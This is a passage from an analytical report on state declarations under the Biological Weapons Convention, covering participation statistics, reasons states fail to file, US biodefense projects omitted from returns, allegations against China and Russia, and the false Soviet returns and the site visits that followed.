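Whether the state has also broken the treaty depends mainly on what it concealed. If it hid a vaccine project that the BWC permits, it has misled the other members about lawful work, and any charge that it broke the treaty would rest on the uncertain argument about Article V. If it hid a weapons program, the program itself violates Article I, and would do so even if the state had declared it truthfully or filed nothing. Russia, for example, acknowledged in its 1992 return that the Soviet Union had failed to comply with the BWC,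 but this admission did not make the violation lawful.

If declarations were legally required, a state that lied in one would break the treaty by lying, even if the activity it concealed was permitted. Other members could challenge it over the false statement without first proving that it had a weapon. Under the BWC, a government that finds a false return has good reason to be suspicious, but it still needs evidence of what the other state was doing.

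## Who files, how late and how fully

In every year from 1987 to 2020, fewer than half of the BWC's members sent in a return, whether they saw filing as a duty or a request. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's 2022 paper lists every return by state and year, starting with 17 in 1987, when the treaty had just over 100 members. Participation first reached half in 2021, when 92 of 183 members filed.

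The growth between those dates was uneven. Returns rose to 43 in 1991 and 52 in 1996, both years when a review conference met, then fell to 35 in 2003. The breakdown of the protocol negotiations in 2001 may have discouraged some governments, but it cannot explain the whole decline, because the count had already dropped to 38 by 1999. The recovery began before the support unit existed. States sent 58 returns in 2006 and 66 in 2007, the first year the unit ran the system and sent reminders.

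CBW Events links a small peak of 83 returns in 2016 to the attention that year's review conference drew to the forms. The number fell to 78 in 2017. Review conferences do not always raise the count, which fell by two in 2011, another conference year, when members were revising the forms.

| Year | Returns | Members | Share of members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 17 | about 103 | about 16% |
| 2020 | 85 | 183 | 46% |
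| 2021 | 92 | 183 | 50% |
| 2023 | 106 | about 185 | about 57% |
| 2024 | 113 | 187 | 60% |
| 2025, to 12 September | 108 | 189 | 57% |

The last row covers only part of a year, and the BWC Implementation Support Unit expected 2025 to set a new record. Feakes, the unit's head, said in mid-August 2025 that about 102 returns had come in, according to the United Nations transcript of his briefing. That was 14 more than at the same point in 2024, so about 88 states had filed by mid-August 2024. Another 25 filed by the end of that year. If 25 more filed after mid-August 2025, the 2025 total would be about 127, or two-thirds of the members. That estimate may be too high, because some of the states that filed late in 2024 may have filed earlier in 2025.

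### Filing once and filing every year

Feakes reported that 63 members, exactly a third of the membership, filed every year from 2020 to 2025. The unit's figures for 2017 to 2021 show a similar number, 65, filing every year. Another 36 filed in some of those five years, and 82 in none.

The number of members that have never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025, according to the United Nations transcript. The 2020 figure may be somewhat high. The unit's own state-by-state table lists 52 members with no returns by the end of 2021, and only three states filed for the first time that year, so about 55 had never filed at the end of 2020. The drop is large on either figure, particularly since several new states joined the treaty in the meantime.

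A state comes off the list of members that have never filed once it sends one return, even if it never sends another. By the end of 2021, 23 members had filed exactly once, including North Korea, whose only return dates from 1990. Iceland had filed three times and San Marino seven, but neither sent anything between 2017 and 2021.

The participation rate can vary a good deal with the measure used. The BWC Implementation Support Unit counted 19 BWC members in the Middle East, which it defines broadly enough to include Mauritania and Comoros. Seventeen of them (89 percent) had filed at least once since 1987, 13 (68 percent) had filed in at least three of the past five years, and 12 (63 percent) had filed in 2025 by mid-September.

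### How late the returns are

Most members missed the 15 April deadline in 2025, but the share that met it had risen to 35 percent (67 states), from 21 percent (39 states) in 2020. The 2020 figure may be a poor baseline because the deadline fell in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the health ministries that supply much of the information had more urgent work.

Many returns arrive after the deadline. More than half of the 85 returns in 2020 were late, as were at least 41 of the 108 that the unit had received by September 2025. UNODA tells governments that a late return is much better than none, which is sensible advice for an official who has missed the deadline and might otherwise skip that year.

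Late filing matters because even returns filed on time contain old information. A project can be more than 15 months old when a state declares it on time, and almost two years old if the state files in December.

A legal duty to report would not necessarily make governments more punctual. The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, requires its members to report on certain transfers. Only 46 of them, or 40 percent, filed their 2025 reports on time, down from 44 percent in each of the two previous years, according to Blick's *Inquiète, la Suisse observe l'opacité des ventes d'armes*. The European Union has asked for both technical help and political outreach to raise reporting rates under that treaty, according to the Brussels Times' *EU pushes for arms trade transparency, backing global solutions to reporting failures*. The 40 percent rate is not much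 better than the BWC's 35 percent. The comparison is rough because the two treaties' forms ask for different things, but it gives little support to the idea that the BWC's low numbers come mainly from the weak legal status of its forms.

### What counts as a return

A small country can meet its whole commitment by ticking "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare" for every measure on the cover sheet. This single page counts as much in the yearly total of returns as a long return from a country with several military laboratories.

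A state that ticks "Nothing new to declare" refers readers to an earlier return, which may itself refer to one before it, whereas "Nothing to declare" at least describes the present. If a state described its biodefense program in 2015 and has ticked "Nothing new to declare" ever since, other governments have to rely on staff and funding figures from a decade ago. The answer also suits part 2 of Form A badly, because funding and recent publications will change in almost any active program. An official who ticks the box probably means that nothing important has changed, but the form sets no threshold for how big a change must be to count as new.

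As the BWC Implementation Support Unit pointed out in its 2022 paper, the cover sheet also does not list the two questions in part 1 of Form A separately. A single tick may therefore not show which question the state was answering. The unit draws its statistics from the cover sheets, and it told members that this problem and states' differing use of the boxes make it hard to prepare accurate data.

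Some returns are deliberately incomplete because the state is starting with a single form, a practice Japan has encouraged. This follows a "step-by-step" approach that members agreed to consider in 2012 and 2013. They added that a state would face no negative consequences if its first attempt was "less than perfect". A draft that the working group discussed in August 2025 supported the approach.

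There is a good case for this approach, because an official who has found the country's biosafety laws but is still waiting for an answer from the army can send Form E now, and the first return is usually the hardest. But the approach makes the totals harder to interpret. If states used it as intended, the record of 113 returns in 2024 included partial ones, and the total doesn't show how many or which forms were missing. A state could file every year for five years without submitting Form A and still appear in the statistics as a regular participant.

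The support unit may not analyze returns, so it cannot separate the full ones from the thin ones. At the August 2025 meeting, the Swiss delegate noted that the unit reports only the number of returns and asked for an account with "a qualitative dimension". ATT Monitor, a group that follows the Arms Trade Treaty, makes this kind of assessment of arms trade reports. It checks whether each report is public, separates types of weapon, names the trading partners, distinguishes licenses from deliveries, and gives quantities or values. For 2024 it judged only 26 reports, or 23 percent of those due, to be transparent enough, as Blick reported. If someone applied a similar test to BWC returns, the share of members passing it would certainly be lower than 60 percent, but the yearly totals don't show how much lower.

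Members who want to improve the forms must choose between getting more returns and getting more detailed ones. CBW Events asks whether simpler forms would still provide useful information, and whether more demanding ones would drive states away. Governments that mainly want to see what other militaries are doing would presumably accept fewer returns in exchange for more detail. Extra questions would only mean more work for a small state with no biodefense program.

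### Why states do not file

Governments that never file have told the support unit very little about why. Most of the evidence comes from officials who take part or have at least attended a workshop, and their problems may differ from those of officials who stay away.

According to the United Nations transcript, Feakes gave a list of difficulties that the unit has heard about or observed:

- officials know little about the forms, or about the treaty more generally;
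- the official responsible often has no legal power to demand information from other ministries and institutions;
- governments lack staff, or give other work priority;
- the time available before 15 April is too short;
- no national arrangement exists for gathering the answers.

These difficulties compound each other. In most countries the official has to ask several ministries for answers and depends on their goodwill, which takes time. If the official then moves to another post, the successor has to start again.

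A survey from late 2024 suggests that turnover is common among national contact points, the officials whom members name to handle the forms. The support unit held a workshop for contact points from about 90 states, and about 60 participants answered the survey. Of these, 42 percent had worked on returns for only one or two years, and a third spent more than two weeks preparing their country's return. Almost half felt they needed help, with 39 percent wanting some guidance and 10 percent a great deal. The survey probably understates these difficulties across the whole membership, because half of the members were not represented at the workshop.

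By January 2022, 129 members had designated a contact point responsible for the return, but only 92 had filed one in 2021. At least 37 members with a contact point therefore did not file that year.

Lack of capacity is a convincing explanation for a country like Nauru or Niue, where a handful of civil servants deal with every treaty it has joined. It is less convincing for Indonesia, which filed four returns in earlier years and none between 2017 and 2021. A government that has filed before knows how to do it. Such a government may have decided the work was not worthwhile, and CBW Events suggests that uncertainty about what the forms achieve may hold some states back. Others may not want to disclose anything about their laboratories, though they are unlikely to say so.

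A new member willing to file may be unsure which year its first return should cover. At the August 2025 meeting, Germany asked whether it should be the year the state joined or the year before. Feakes had no precise answer and said it depended partly on the state.

### What the training changed

Since 2022 the support unit has run 55 training events on the forms at the request of members. The events reached 1,888 people from 145 member states, and experts from 22 countries explained how their own countries prepare returns. The unit concentrates on states that have never filed or file irregularly. It also reviews drafts and offers an online course.

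Filings since then fit the view that training helps. One state filed for the first time in 2020, and nine did in the first seven and a half months of 2025. Mauritania and the State of Palestine had never filed by the end of 2021, but the BWC Implementation Support Unit now counts both among the regular filers in their region.

It is harder to tell how much of the increase the training caused. Returns had been rising every year since 2017 when the current program began, although the unit had run some online sessions in 2020 and 2021. Feakes himself partly credited greater interest among governments. More than three-quarters of members have sent someone to be trained, so few untrained states remain for comparison, and those are probably the least interested. The new electronic platform, which opened in March 2024, probably contributed less. Only 30 of the first 102 returns in 2025 came through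 it, and most states still emailed their forms.

Voluntary donations pay for most of this work. In the United Nations transcript, Feakes warned that progress could reverse if the donations stopped, and suggested that members consider paying for some of the work from their regular contributions. Iran argued at the same meeting that voluntary funds would be enough for a proposed network to help states with their forms. The recent figures therefore depend partly on a few donors continuing to fund help with other governments' forms.

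### States that have biodefense programs

A rising total reassures other governments about biodefense only if the states that run biodefense programs are among those filing. The largest military powers have filed almost every year. From 1987 to 2021, the five permanent members of the Security Council sent 169 of a possible 175 returns, or 97 percent. The United States, Russia and the United Kingdom filed in all 35 years, China missed only the first two, and France missed four, the last in 2003. Even that year, when only 35 states filed, the other four permanent members all did.

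Canada, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain also filed in each of those 35 years. All six are wealthy states with well-staffed ministries, like many of the others that rarely miss a year.

Some other countries with large armed forces have filed less regularly. India sent two returns in the first 22 years and then filed every year from 2009 to 2021. Pakistan filed once before 2019. Iran had sent 11 returns by 2021, but only one from 2017 to 2021. All three governments had scientists and officials who could complete a form, so the five permanent members are not a reliable guide to how every militarily significant state behaves.

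Calculating a proper participation rate requires the number of states with biodefense programs, which the published statistics do not include. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's 2022 paper lists who had filed, but not how many had answered "yes" to the question in part 2 of Form A about whether they had a program. Outsiders cannot count the answers because about 65 percent of the 2025 returns were open only to member states. A member government could count them by going through the returns one by one.

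That count would still not be enough to calculate the participation rate among states with programs, because it would omit those that did not file or that filed and answered "no". If 30 states answered "yes" in a given year, all 30 would have filed, so the participation rate among them would always be 100 percent. To find the omitted states, a government would need information from outside the returns.

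Of the 52 members that had never filed by the end of 2021, 25 are in Africa, nine are Pacific island states and seven are Caribbean islands. Few of these countries are likely to have a military biodefense program to declare, so their absence doesn't hide much military research, though it lowers the participation rate considerably.

Not filing does hide other things. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has had repeated outbreaks of Ebola, and its laboratories have long experience with the disease, but it had not filed a return by 2021. Other members could learn about the outbreaks from the World Health Organization, but they had no statement from the government about its laboratories or its laws on dangerous pathogens. Venezuela and Viet Nam had not filed either, though both are sizeable countries with some relevant science.

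The rate also leaves out countries that have not joined the treaty. Israel has not signed it, and Egypt and Syria have signed but not ratified it. Even if all 189 members filed next year and the rate reached 100 percent, other governments in the Middle East would still have no declaration from these three states, whose activities concern them.

The overall rate is therefore best read as a measure of how many governments can put together some kind of return and choose to send it. It helps show where training is needed and whether members still take the exchange seriously. But it can be badly misleading about how much biodefense work states have declared, because it gives Nauru the same weight as China. If all five permanent members of the UN Security Council had withheld their returns in 2024, the total would have fallen from 113 to 108, still higher than in 2023.

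## Activities left out of returns

A state can file a return every year and still leave out the work that other governments most want to know about. Such an omission is harder to spot than a missing return because the document looks complete. The best-documented example is the United States, which had filed every year since 1987 and had long been prominent in efforts to enforce the ban on biological weapons.

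### Three secret American projects

On 4 September 2001, the New York Times article *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) described secret US research that copied the main steps a state or terrorist group would take to build a biological arsenal. Officials told the reporters that the aim was to understand the threat. The article covered three projects, each under a different agency.

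The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) began a project called Clear Vision in 1997. The agency had reports that at least one country was trying to buy a Soviet-designed bomblet, a miniature bomb that releases germs as a fine mist. Its spies could not obtain one, so the CIA had a replica built and tested how well it spread a simulant, a harmless substance that behaves like a germ used in weapons. Intelligence officials said the replica had no fuse and could not have worked as a weapon.

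The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon, ran a project called Bacchus. Its experts built a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from equipment that anyone could buy, and produced only simulants there. Pentagon officials said the project showed how easily a terrorist or a hostile state could build such a plant. According to Milton Leitenberg's *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*, the agency also wanted to learn whether buying the parts, building the plant and running it would leave signs that an intelligence service could detect.

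Jefferson belonged to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency. Russian scientists had reported in 1997 that anthrax they had modified with genes from another bacterium overcame Russia's anthrax vaccine in hamsters. The United States asked for a sample to test against its own vaccine but did not get one. In early 2001 the agency began planning to make the strain itself. On the day the article appeared, a Pentagon spokeswoman, Victoria Clarke, said that nobody in the US government had yet made it but that the department planned to proceed, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *News Briefing* (2001). Leitenberg reports that final approval came in mid-October.

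*Defending Against Biodefence* (Rosenberg 2003) pointed out that none of this work had appeared in US returns. Barbara Hatch Rosenberg chaired a working group on biological weapons at the Federation of American Scientists. The case for declaring the work was stronger for some projects than for others. Clear Vision and Bacchus had involved building and testing during the 1990s, so the returns for those years could have described them. The anthrax plan dated from 2001, the return filed that April covered 2000, and Form A does not cover future plans, so the United States could have left out the new strain and still answered correctly. That reasoning does not apply to Jefferson as a whole, which had been running since 1997.

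Other omissions became known soon afterwards. Around 1992 the US Army's Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland began using two sealed chambers, of 70 and 155 cubic meters, to study how explosions and sprays spread micro-organisms through the air. A third chamber opened at the Nevada Test Site in about 1998. Leitenberg found none of them in US returns. For comparison, the Australia Group, a set of states that coordinate their export controls, restricts sales of such chambers if they are one cubic meter or larger.

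The Edgewood chambers were not classified. Rosenberg found the experiments planned for them in an appendix to a Department of Energy report for the year 2000, so secrecy cannot explain why the chambers were missing from the return. A better explanation may be that the form has no specific question about sealed chambers. She also reported that Edgewood had made hundreds of bomblets in the late 1990s, but that claim relies on one unnamed source and deserves less weight than the rest.

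### The government's defense

RFE/RL (2001) reported that the White House acknowledged the research the day the article appeared and called it purely defensive. Clarke said that lawyers had reviewed the work and that officials had briefed Congress. The policy behind it dated from 1969, when President Nixon ended the American weapons program. His directive limited research to defensive purposes but allowed work on the "offensive aspects" of biological agents where defense required it. NTI's *United States Biological Overview* states that the country has had no offensive program since then.

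Some American officials and former officials were less sure that the work was lawful. After the CIA finished testing its bomblet, a State Department official argued that the treaty bans developing weapons for any reason, and so forbids even a partial model of a germ bomb. Government lawyers had earlier concluded otherwise. Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, called the government's reading of the treaty a "gross misrepresentation", according to *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger, 2001). James Leonard, who had led the US delegation that negotiated the treaty, told the Times that the research was "foolish, but not illegal".

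Even if the lawyers were right, their conclusion does not justify the omission. Part 2 of Form A is for lawful defensive programs, so a project that a government considers legitimate biodefense falls within its subject.

Secrecy was the more serious argument. Clarke said that hostile countries should learn as little as possible about how the United States protects itself. Officials who opposed inspections similarly told Miller and colleagues that inspections would give adversaries a road map to the country's most serious vulnerabilities. The argument has some merit, because a state that declares it is testing its vaccine against a particular strain also reveals that it is not certain the vaccine works against that strain.

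But the argument applies to some details more than others. Clarke told a reporter that she did not think the level of detail in the article had harmed the program. The article gave the agencies, purposes, contractor and types of equipment, which is more than most facility sheets contain. Rosenberg concluded that the government could have declared the projects and kept sensitive results secret. In a November 2002 draft code of conduct for biodefense, a coalition of nongovernmental organizations accepted that states may need to keep results confidential, but not the types or locations of their work.

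A third defense is that the form did not clearly cover the projects. This argument comes from critics trying to explain why the projects were left out, not from Clarke, and nobody at her briefing mentioned the forms. Leitenberg thought the government was relying on the "substantial proportion" wording, under which a site needs a facility sheet only if biodefense takes up enough of its resources. Rosenberg thought officials had assumed that only the Defense Department's official biodefense program counted.

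The threshold could justify omitting a facility sheet. For example, officials would have needed to file one for the Nevada plant if they treated it as a separate facility, but might not have if they treated it as part of a much larger site. However, the threshold does not apply to the earlier questions in part 2, which concern the program as a whole. The answers to those questions could have covered Clear Vision and Bacchus in two sentences. Only the reading Rosenberg suspected would leave them out entirely, and it is hard to reconcile with a form about "national" programs.

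### Why critics thought the work belonged in the forms

Rosenberg writes that two months before the article appeared, Donald Mahley, the chief US negotiator on the treaty, told a congressional subcommittee that several agencies did biological work that raised "ambiguities" about its purpose. He gave this as a reason for the agencies' resistance to proposed monitoring. BWC members created the forms to reduce such ambiguities, but a return that covers vaccine trials and leaves out replica bombs omits the work most likely to alarm other governments.

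Some American officials told the Times that the United States would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had built a model bomb and a germ factory while planning more potent anthrax. In 1993 Russia's foreign intelligence service published a list of signs that a state might be developing biological weapons. The list included secret biomedical research programs and equipment for studying how biological aerosols behave, both of which the United States had.

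Leonard thought that openness was itself evidence of good intentions. When the press exposes a secret program, he said, people ignore the lawyers' fine distinctions and assume the worst. Elisa Harris, who handled biological weapons policy on the White House's National Security Council staff until 2001, did not think that either country's anthrax work violated the treaty, though both raised legitimate concerns. But she pointed out in *Research Not to be Hidden* that the Pentagon had heard of the Russian work because the scientists presented it at an international conference and published it in a journal.

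Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director of intelligence at the CIA, told members of Congress in November 2001 that the best place to hide an illegal program is inside a legal one, so states must declare all their legal programs and open them to checks (U.S. House of Representatives, *The Biological Weapons Convention*, 2001). A cheater would then have to choose between working at a declared site, where an inspector might notice something odd, and setting up a wholly secret operation, where any discovery would be damning.

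MacEachin assumed inspections, which the BWC does not have, so the first of those risks hardly exists under the present forms. The second could exist without inspectors, but only if honest states declare everything. Once a state with no weapons program is known to leave lawful laboratories off its returns, any other state can claim that its own undeclared laboratory is lawful too if someone finds it. A European official also told Brugger that the revelations would make it easier for others to claim that their work was legitimate biodefense.

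The omission had little consequence for the United States at the time. European governments said nothing in public about the reports, and a week later attention shifted to the 11 September attacks. Rosenberg wrote that allied governments were privately dismayed.

American officials now draw on civilian departments as well as the Pentagon when they prepare a return, and the United States offers to help other BWC members coordinate their agencies to gather the information. Shearer and colleagues note that the country filed two returns in 2023, one public and one restricted. The restricted version presumably contains more, but every BWC member can read it, including Russia, China and Iran. The United States would not show those governments classified work. The broader returns improve on those of the 1990s, but a project like Clear Vision could still be left out today.

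### How work drops out of a return

Secrecy rules are the simplest cause. Officials preparing a return either lack the security clearance to know about a classified project or are forbidden to list it. The American program was once fairly open. In 1989 the Defense Department stated that all its biodefense work was unclassified, although some results might be secret, and it listed every government facility and contractor involved. Rosenberg dates the move toward secrecy to the 1990s, after the Gulf War, the accounts of Soviet defectors and attempted biological attacks by a Japanese cult. Clarke said, however, that Jefferson's existence had never been secret, only the details, so the return could at least have named it.

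Agencies may also fail to tell one another what they are doing. The Pentagon did not report its germ factory to the White House, and former officials told Miller and colleagues that nobody had briefed President Clinton on any of the three projects. According to Leitenberg, the National Security Council official responsible for biological weapons did not know about two of them. Whoever compiled the American return is unlikely to have known more. Ignorance is a weaker excuse for leaving out Clear Vision, because the White House had reviewed it and at least one State Department official had argued that it was illegal.

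Some officials may have believed that the treaty did not apply to their department. A report on a November 2000 meeting in London, where British and American defense officials discussed non-lethal weapons, stated that treaties including the BWC did not apply to the US Departments of Justice or Energy. It suggested that those departments could take on promising technologies that the Pentagon was barred from pursuing. Leitenberg rightly calls this idea ludicrous, because the treaty binds the whole state. The document was only a meeting report, so it does not establish official US policy, but an Energy Department manager who shared its view would have seen no reason to contribute to the return. Leitenberg found that the returns covered only part of the work of the Defense Department and its contractors, and included nothing from the Energy Department or the CIA.

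Contractors make it harder to get a full account of a program. Battelle, a private research institute, tested the bomblet for the CIA, and the Defense Intelligence Agency chose Battelle's laboratory in West Jefferson, Ohio, to make the modified anthrax. Each agency would know about its own contract but perhaps not the other's. Because the form does not require contractors' names, a contractor could do sensitive work for several agencies at one site without any of them declaring the site, and readers of the return would not learn how much of it was done there.

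Many omissions have more ordinary causes. Shearer and colleagues heard concerns about missing or wrong information from numerous interviewees, and were told that some of it comes from translation, different ideas of what biodefense includes, or mistakes. Governments with few staff may be unable to check a return before sending it. Several delegations also said they start from the previous year's return and update it where necessary. This saves time, but a laboratory missing from one year's return will probably be missing from the next.

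The same interviewees thought states were unlikely to report anything incriminating, or anything that others could not already find out. If they are right, the returns will be most complete on activities that others could learn about without them. This fits the American case fairly well, since the returns described the known military program and left out the projects that outsiders had no other way of learning about. The Edgewood chambers are an exception.

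### Accusations against China and Russia

The United States now accuses other governments of leaving activities out of their returns. Each year its State Department reports on whether other countries comply with arms control agreements. The April 2025 edition (State Department, 2025) has sections on four BWC members: China, North Korea, Iran and Russia.

China also files returns regularly, but the United States alleges in its report that these returns do not identify two military laboratories, in Beijing and Lingbao, that it links to biological warfare (The Washington Times, 2025). It also alleges that the returns leave out research on powerful marine toxins at Chinese institutions. In an earlier edition, the United States accused China of doing offensive work until 1987, three years after China joined the treaty, and of not disclosing the full extent of that work (The Washington Times, 2022).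 It also said that Chinese officials had refused two years in a row to meet and discuss these concerns. China maintains that it complies with the Convention and has never had an offensive program.

If the two laboratories exist and do biodefense research, the accusation is similar to the one critics made against the United States in 2001, and it leaves room for the same excuses. Part 2 covers the study of toxins, so a military program to defend against them belongs there. A civilian institute that studies venoms to find new drugs does not, unless it has a maximum-containment laboratory. China could also argue that biodefense was not a substantial proportion of either laboratory's work. Outsiders cannot settle the matter from the published charge. Leitenberg complained two decades ago that the US government had never released the evidence behind its accusations about biological weapons and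 had worded them with terms such as "may" and "likely". A government protecting its intelligence sources has good reason to do both, but other states must then decide how far to trust Washington.

The accusation against Russia goes further. The State Department found in 2021 that Russia "maintains an offensive BW program" in violation of the treaty, as quoted in a bill in the U.S. Congress. Russia's foreign ministry dismissed that year's report as "information noise" that lacked conclusive evidence, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. In April 2024 the State Department repeated the charge and named a site, the 48th Central Scientific Research Institute near Sergiev Posad, north-east of Moscow. That month the institute's head described it as part of Russia's "biological defense system", The Geopost reports.

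Anyone can view this site in commercial satellite images. Soviet scientists had worked there on turning the viruses that cause smallpox and Ebola into weapons, and it remained closed to the foreign inspectors who saw other Russian facilities in the 1990s. The Kyiv Independent's *Satellite images show expansion at Soviet-era bioweapons lab in Russia* describes an analysis of images from Planet Labs and Maxar that the Washington Post published in October 2024. Major building work had begun soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The Lowy Institute reports ten new buildings with a total of more than 250,000 square feet (about 23,000 square meters) of space.

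Experts saw several features of the site as signs of high-containment laboratories, according to Euromaidan Press' *Satellite images show unusual expansion at closed Soviet biolaboratory near Sergiev Posad*. Four buildings had an unusually large amount of air-handling equipment, and an underground tunnel connected the laboratory to what looked like its own small power plant. The Russian military had not hidden the construction, and photographs taken before one building had a roof showed it divided into compartments, in a layout consistent with maximum containment.

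These images show what was built and suggest what it is for, but they are not evidence of an omission, because a state does not have to declare a laboratory that is still under construction. Once any maximum-containment laboratories there are in use, Russia should declare them, and other members can then compare the declared floor area with the images. The comparison will be rough, because filters, pumps and offices take up most of a high-containment building. A return that listed a few hundred square meters of laboratory might therefore be accurate, but one that listed nothing new would be very hard to explain. The images would not show whether the work inside was defensive.

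NTI's *Russian Biological Facility Build-up Underscores Need for Enhanced Transparency* cites the construction as a reason for more openness. The construction was also relatively easy to detect from outside, since the site was already famous and the buildings are large. Bacchus was small, and its designers wanted to know whether anyone would notice it.

### Comparing returns with other sources

These cases came to light through leaks, intelligence and satellite images of places that people already suspected, so they do not show how often regular filers leave something out. To estimate that, researchers would have to check a group of returns against scientific papers, budgets, company records and other public information. Such work is rare. Shearer and colleagues, whose own study relied on interviews, describe "a dearth of CBM data analysis". Part of the problem is that independent researchers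 can check only public returns, which made up 31 of the 104 that Shearer and colleagues counted for 2023.

In May 2002 a senior US official accused Cuba of having at least a limited offensive research effort, but gave no evidence. Fidel Castro denied it and said that the doors of Cuba's institutions were open. Leitenberg compared Cuba's annual returns with a paper it had submitted to the 1996 review conference. The returns listed four institutes with level 3 or level 4 laboratories, and the paper listed nine leading biological institutes. Only two institutes were on both lists, so the two documents together named 11.

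That October, a group organized by the Center for Defense Information, an American think tank, visited nine Cuban sites. Five were among the 11, and the other four were on neither list. The visitors did not see two of the institutes Cuba had declared as having high-containment laboratories.

The seven institutes that appear only in the conference paper should not be counted as omissions from Cuba's returns. Cuba described the paper's list as representative rather than complete, and an institute for plant health or veterinary medicine may have no high-containment laboratory to declare. The returns also named two places that the paper did not, including a civil defense research center, so other governments learned something useful from them. Leitenberg's comparison produced a list of places to ask about. Determining whether any of them belonged in a return would have required knowing each laboratory's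 biosafety level and how much of its work was biodefense, and neither list gave that information for the seven institutes.

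## False returns

According to the US government, the projects missing from its returns were defensive. A return is more seriously false when the state filing it has a biological weapons program and presents its laboratories as peaceful. The Soviet Union filed such returns from the first exchange in 1987. South Africa filed its first return in 1993, as it was closing a secret program, and two governments protested that the return was misleading. Enough is now known about both programs to judge how much the returns helped to reveal them.

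### The Soviet program behind the returns

The Soviet Union helped to create the exchange and filed every year. The UNIDIR Newsletter (1991) credits the Soviet Union and the United States with "leading constructive roles" in the agreements of the 1986 conference.

The Soviet weapons program had a military side, under the General Staff, and a nominally civilian side, Biopreparat, which the government set up in 1973, the year after it signed the BWC. *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly 2002) describes Biopreparat as a civilian cover for offensive research, development and production. David Kelly was a British government microbiologist who took part in all the later visits to Soviet, Russian, American and British sites.

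The laboratory form used until 1991 was easy for a dishonest state to falsify, because it required little more than names, locations and a general description of the work. An official could have listed a Biopreparat institute under its real name and address and described it as a center for vaccine research. Satellites and visitors could have confirmed the address, but the false entry would have been the description of the work. Omitting the institute would have hidden it more completely, but someone might have noticed the omission. Either way, other members would have learned nothing about the weapons program, which the Soviet government denied having.

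Soviet leaders had some reason to distrust what other governments declared. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, testimony to the US Congress (2014), describes a disinformation operation that the FBI and the US Army ran against Soviet intelligence from 1965. After President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in November 1969, the operation used a double agent to tell Moscow that the program was secretly continuing. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. The testimony suggests that the messages may have encouraged the Soviet program, though it is hard to know how much weight Soviet leaders gave them. Nixon's announcement was true, but Moscow had a secret source contradicting it and no way to check it, which shows how an honest declaration can fail without verification.

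### How the program came to light

Western suspicion of the Soviet program did not depend on the returns. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* states that the United States had monitored the program for decades. By the mid-1980s, according to Kelly, American and British intelligence had an "impressive catalogue" of information pointing to offensive work after 1975. But it took a defector to get senior policymakers' attention.

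Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to the United Kingdom in late 1989. He could describe the nature and scale of the work. President George H. W. Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher then confronted the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who in 1990 invited American and British experts to visit Biopreparat sites.

The experts visited four institutes in January 1991, choosing places that Pasechnik knew well. The two sides had spent so long negotiating access, team size and vaccinations that Soviet officials had time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk, near Moscow, the hosts closed parts of the main research building on quarantine grounds that Kelly calls spurious. At Koltsovo in Siberia, technical staff said they were working on smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute, staff said the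 test chambers were for agricultural projects.

The visitors recognized these explanations as false largely because they already had Pasechnik's account. Kelly writes that, without clear statements from the Soviet side, the teams used intelligence as the baseline for judging what they saw. A truthful return could have served as that baseline instead.

Soviet experts made a reciprocal visit to four American sites in December 1991. Three of the sites had contributed to the US weapons program before 1969, and the visitors saw derelict equipment and old storage bunkers there. They claimed that the United States was keeping a weapons capability in reserve. Kelly dismisses this as an attempt to match Western complaints, and the condition of the equipment supports him. But the episode shows how a state accused of cheating can use an honest state's old buildings to make a counter-accusation.

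Kanatjan Alibekov, a deputy director of Biopreparat who later called himself Ken Alibek, took part in both sets of visits on the Soviet side. He defected to the United States in 1992 and confirmed that Soviet officials had deceived the visitors before and during the visits. He knew more of Biopreparat than Pasechnik, who had mainly known his own institute and its partners.

By then Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, had admitted that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty, and Russia's 1992 return contained the same admission. The returns became more truthful only after a defection, two years of diplomatic pressure and the collapse of the Soviet Union, which had filed the earlier ones. Kelly thinks the pressure encouraged Yeltsin's admission, but he does not credit the returns with any part in it.

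The admission left questions open, and in September 1992 Russia promised the United States and the United Kingdom that it would clarify what it had written about past programs in Form F. Kelly also faults the form itself, which covers only research and development since 1946. He thinks even a full answer would give too little detail to show a program's scale and achievements, or to support a discussion of complete disarmament.

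### The visits that broke down

Russia made that promise in the Trilateral Agreement, a joint statement with the two Western governments on 14 September 1992. According to the statement, Russia had stopped offensive research, dismantled production lines, closed test facilities and dissolved the defense ministry department in charge of the program. Russia also agreed to allow visits to any non-military biological site at any time, as long as visitors respected commercial secrets.

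The United States did not see the arrangement as one between equals. An American official told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that Russia had to deal with "a 20-year Soviet violation" and that the United States had complied. But the agreement provided for visits in all three countries, and Russia insisted on making its share of them. Kelly considers this demand the first step in the loss of Western confidence, because it drew attention away from Russia, though he accepts that it also kept the process going.

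The first event, in November 1992, was a Russian commission of inquiry into Pasechnik's former institute. Kelly reports that the American and British observers asked the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The commission found nothing improper, but the observers did not accept its conclusion.

American and British teams then visited sites at Pokrov and Berdsk in October 1993, and at Omutninsk and Obolensk in January 1994. They could choose only four sites, so it mattered what counted as one. At Berdsk and Omutninsk, the visitors were also worried about other organizations on the same grounds. Russian officials defined a site by its legal boundaries and would open the neighboring premises only if the visitors gave up a visit elsewhere. Form A has a similar weakness, since it does not define a facility. Despite the restrictions, the teams found signs of large-scale biological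 activity after 1975 at Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk, including space for filling weapons.

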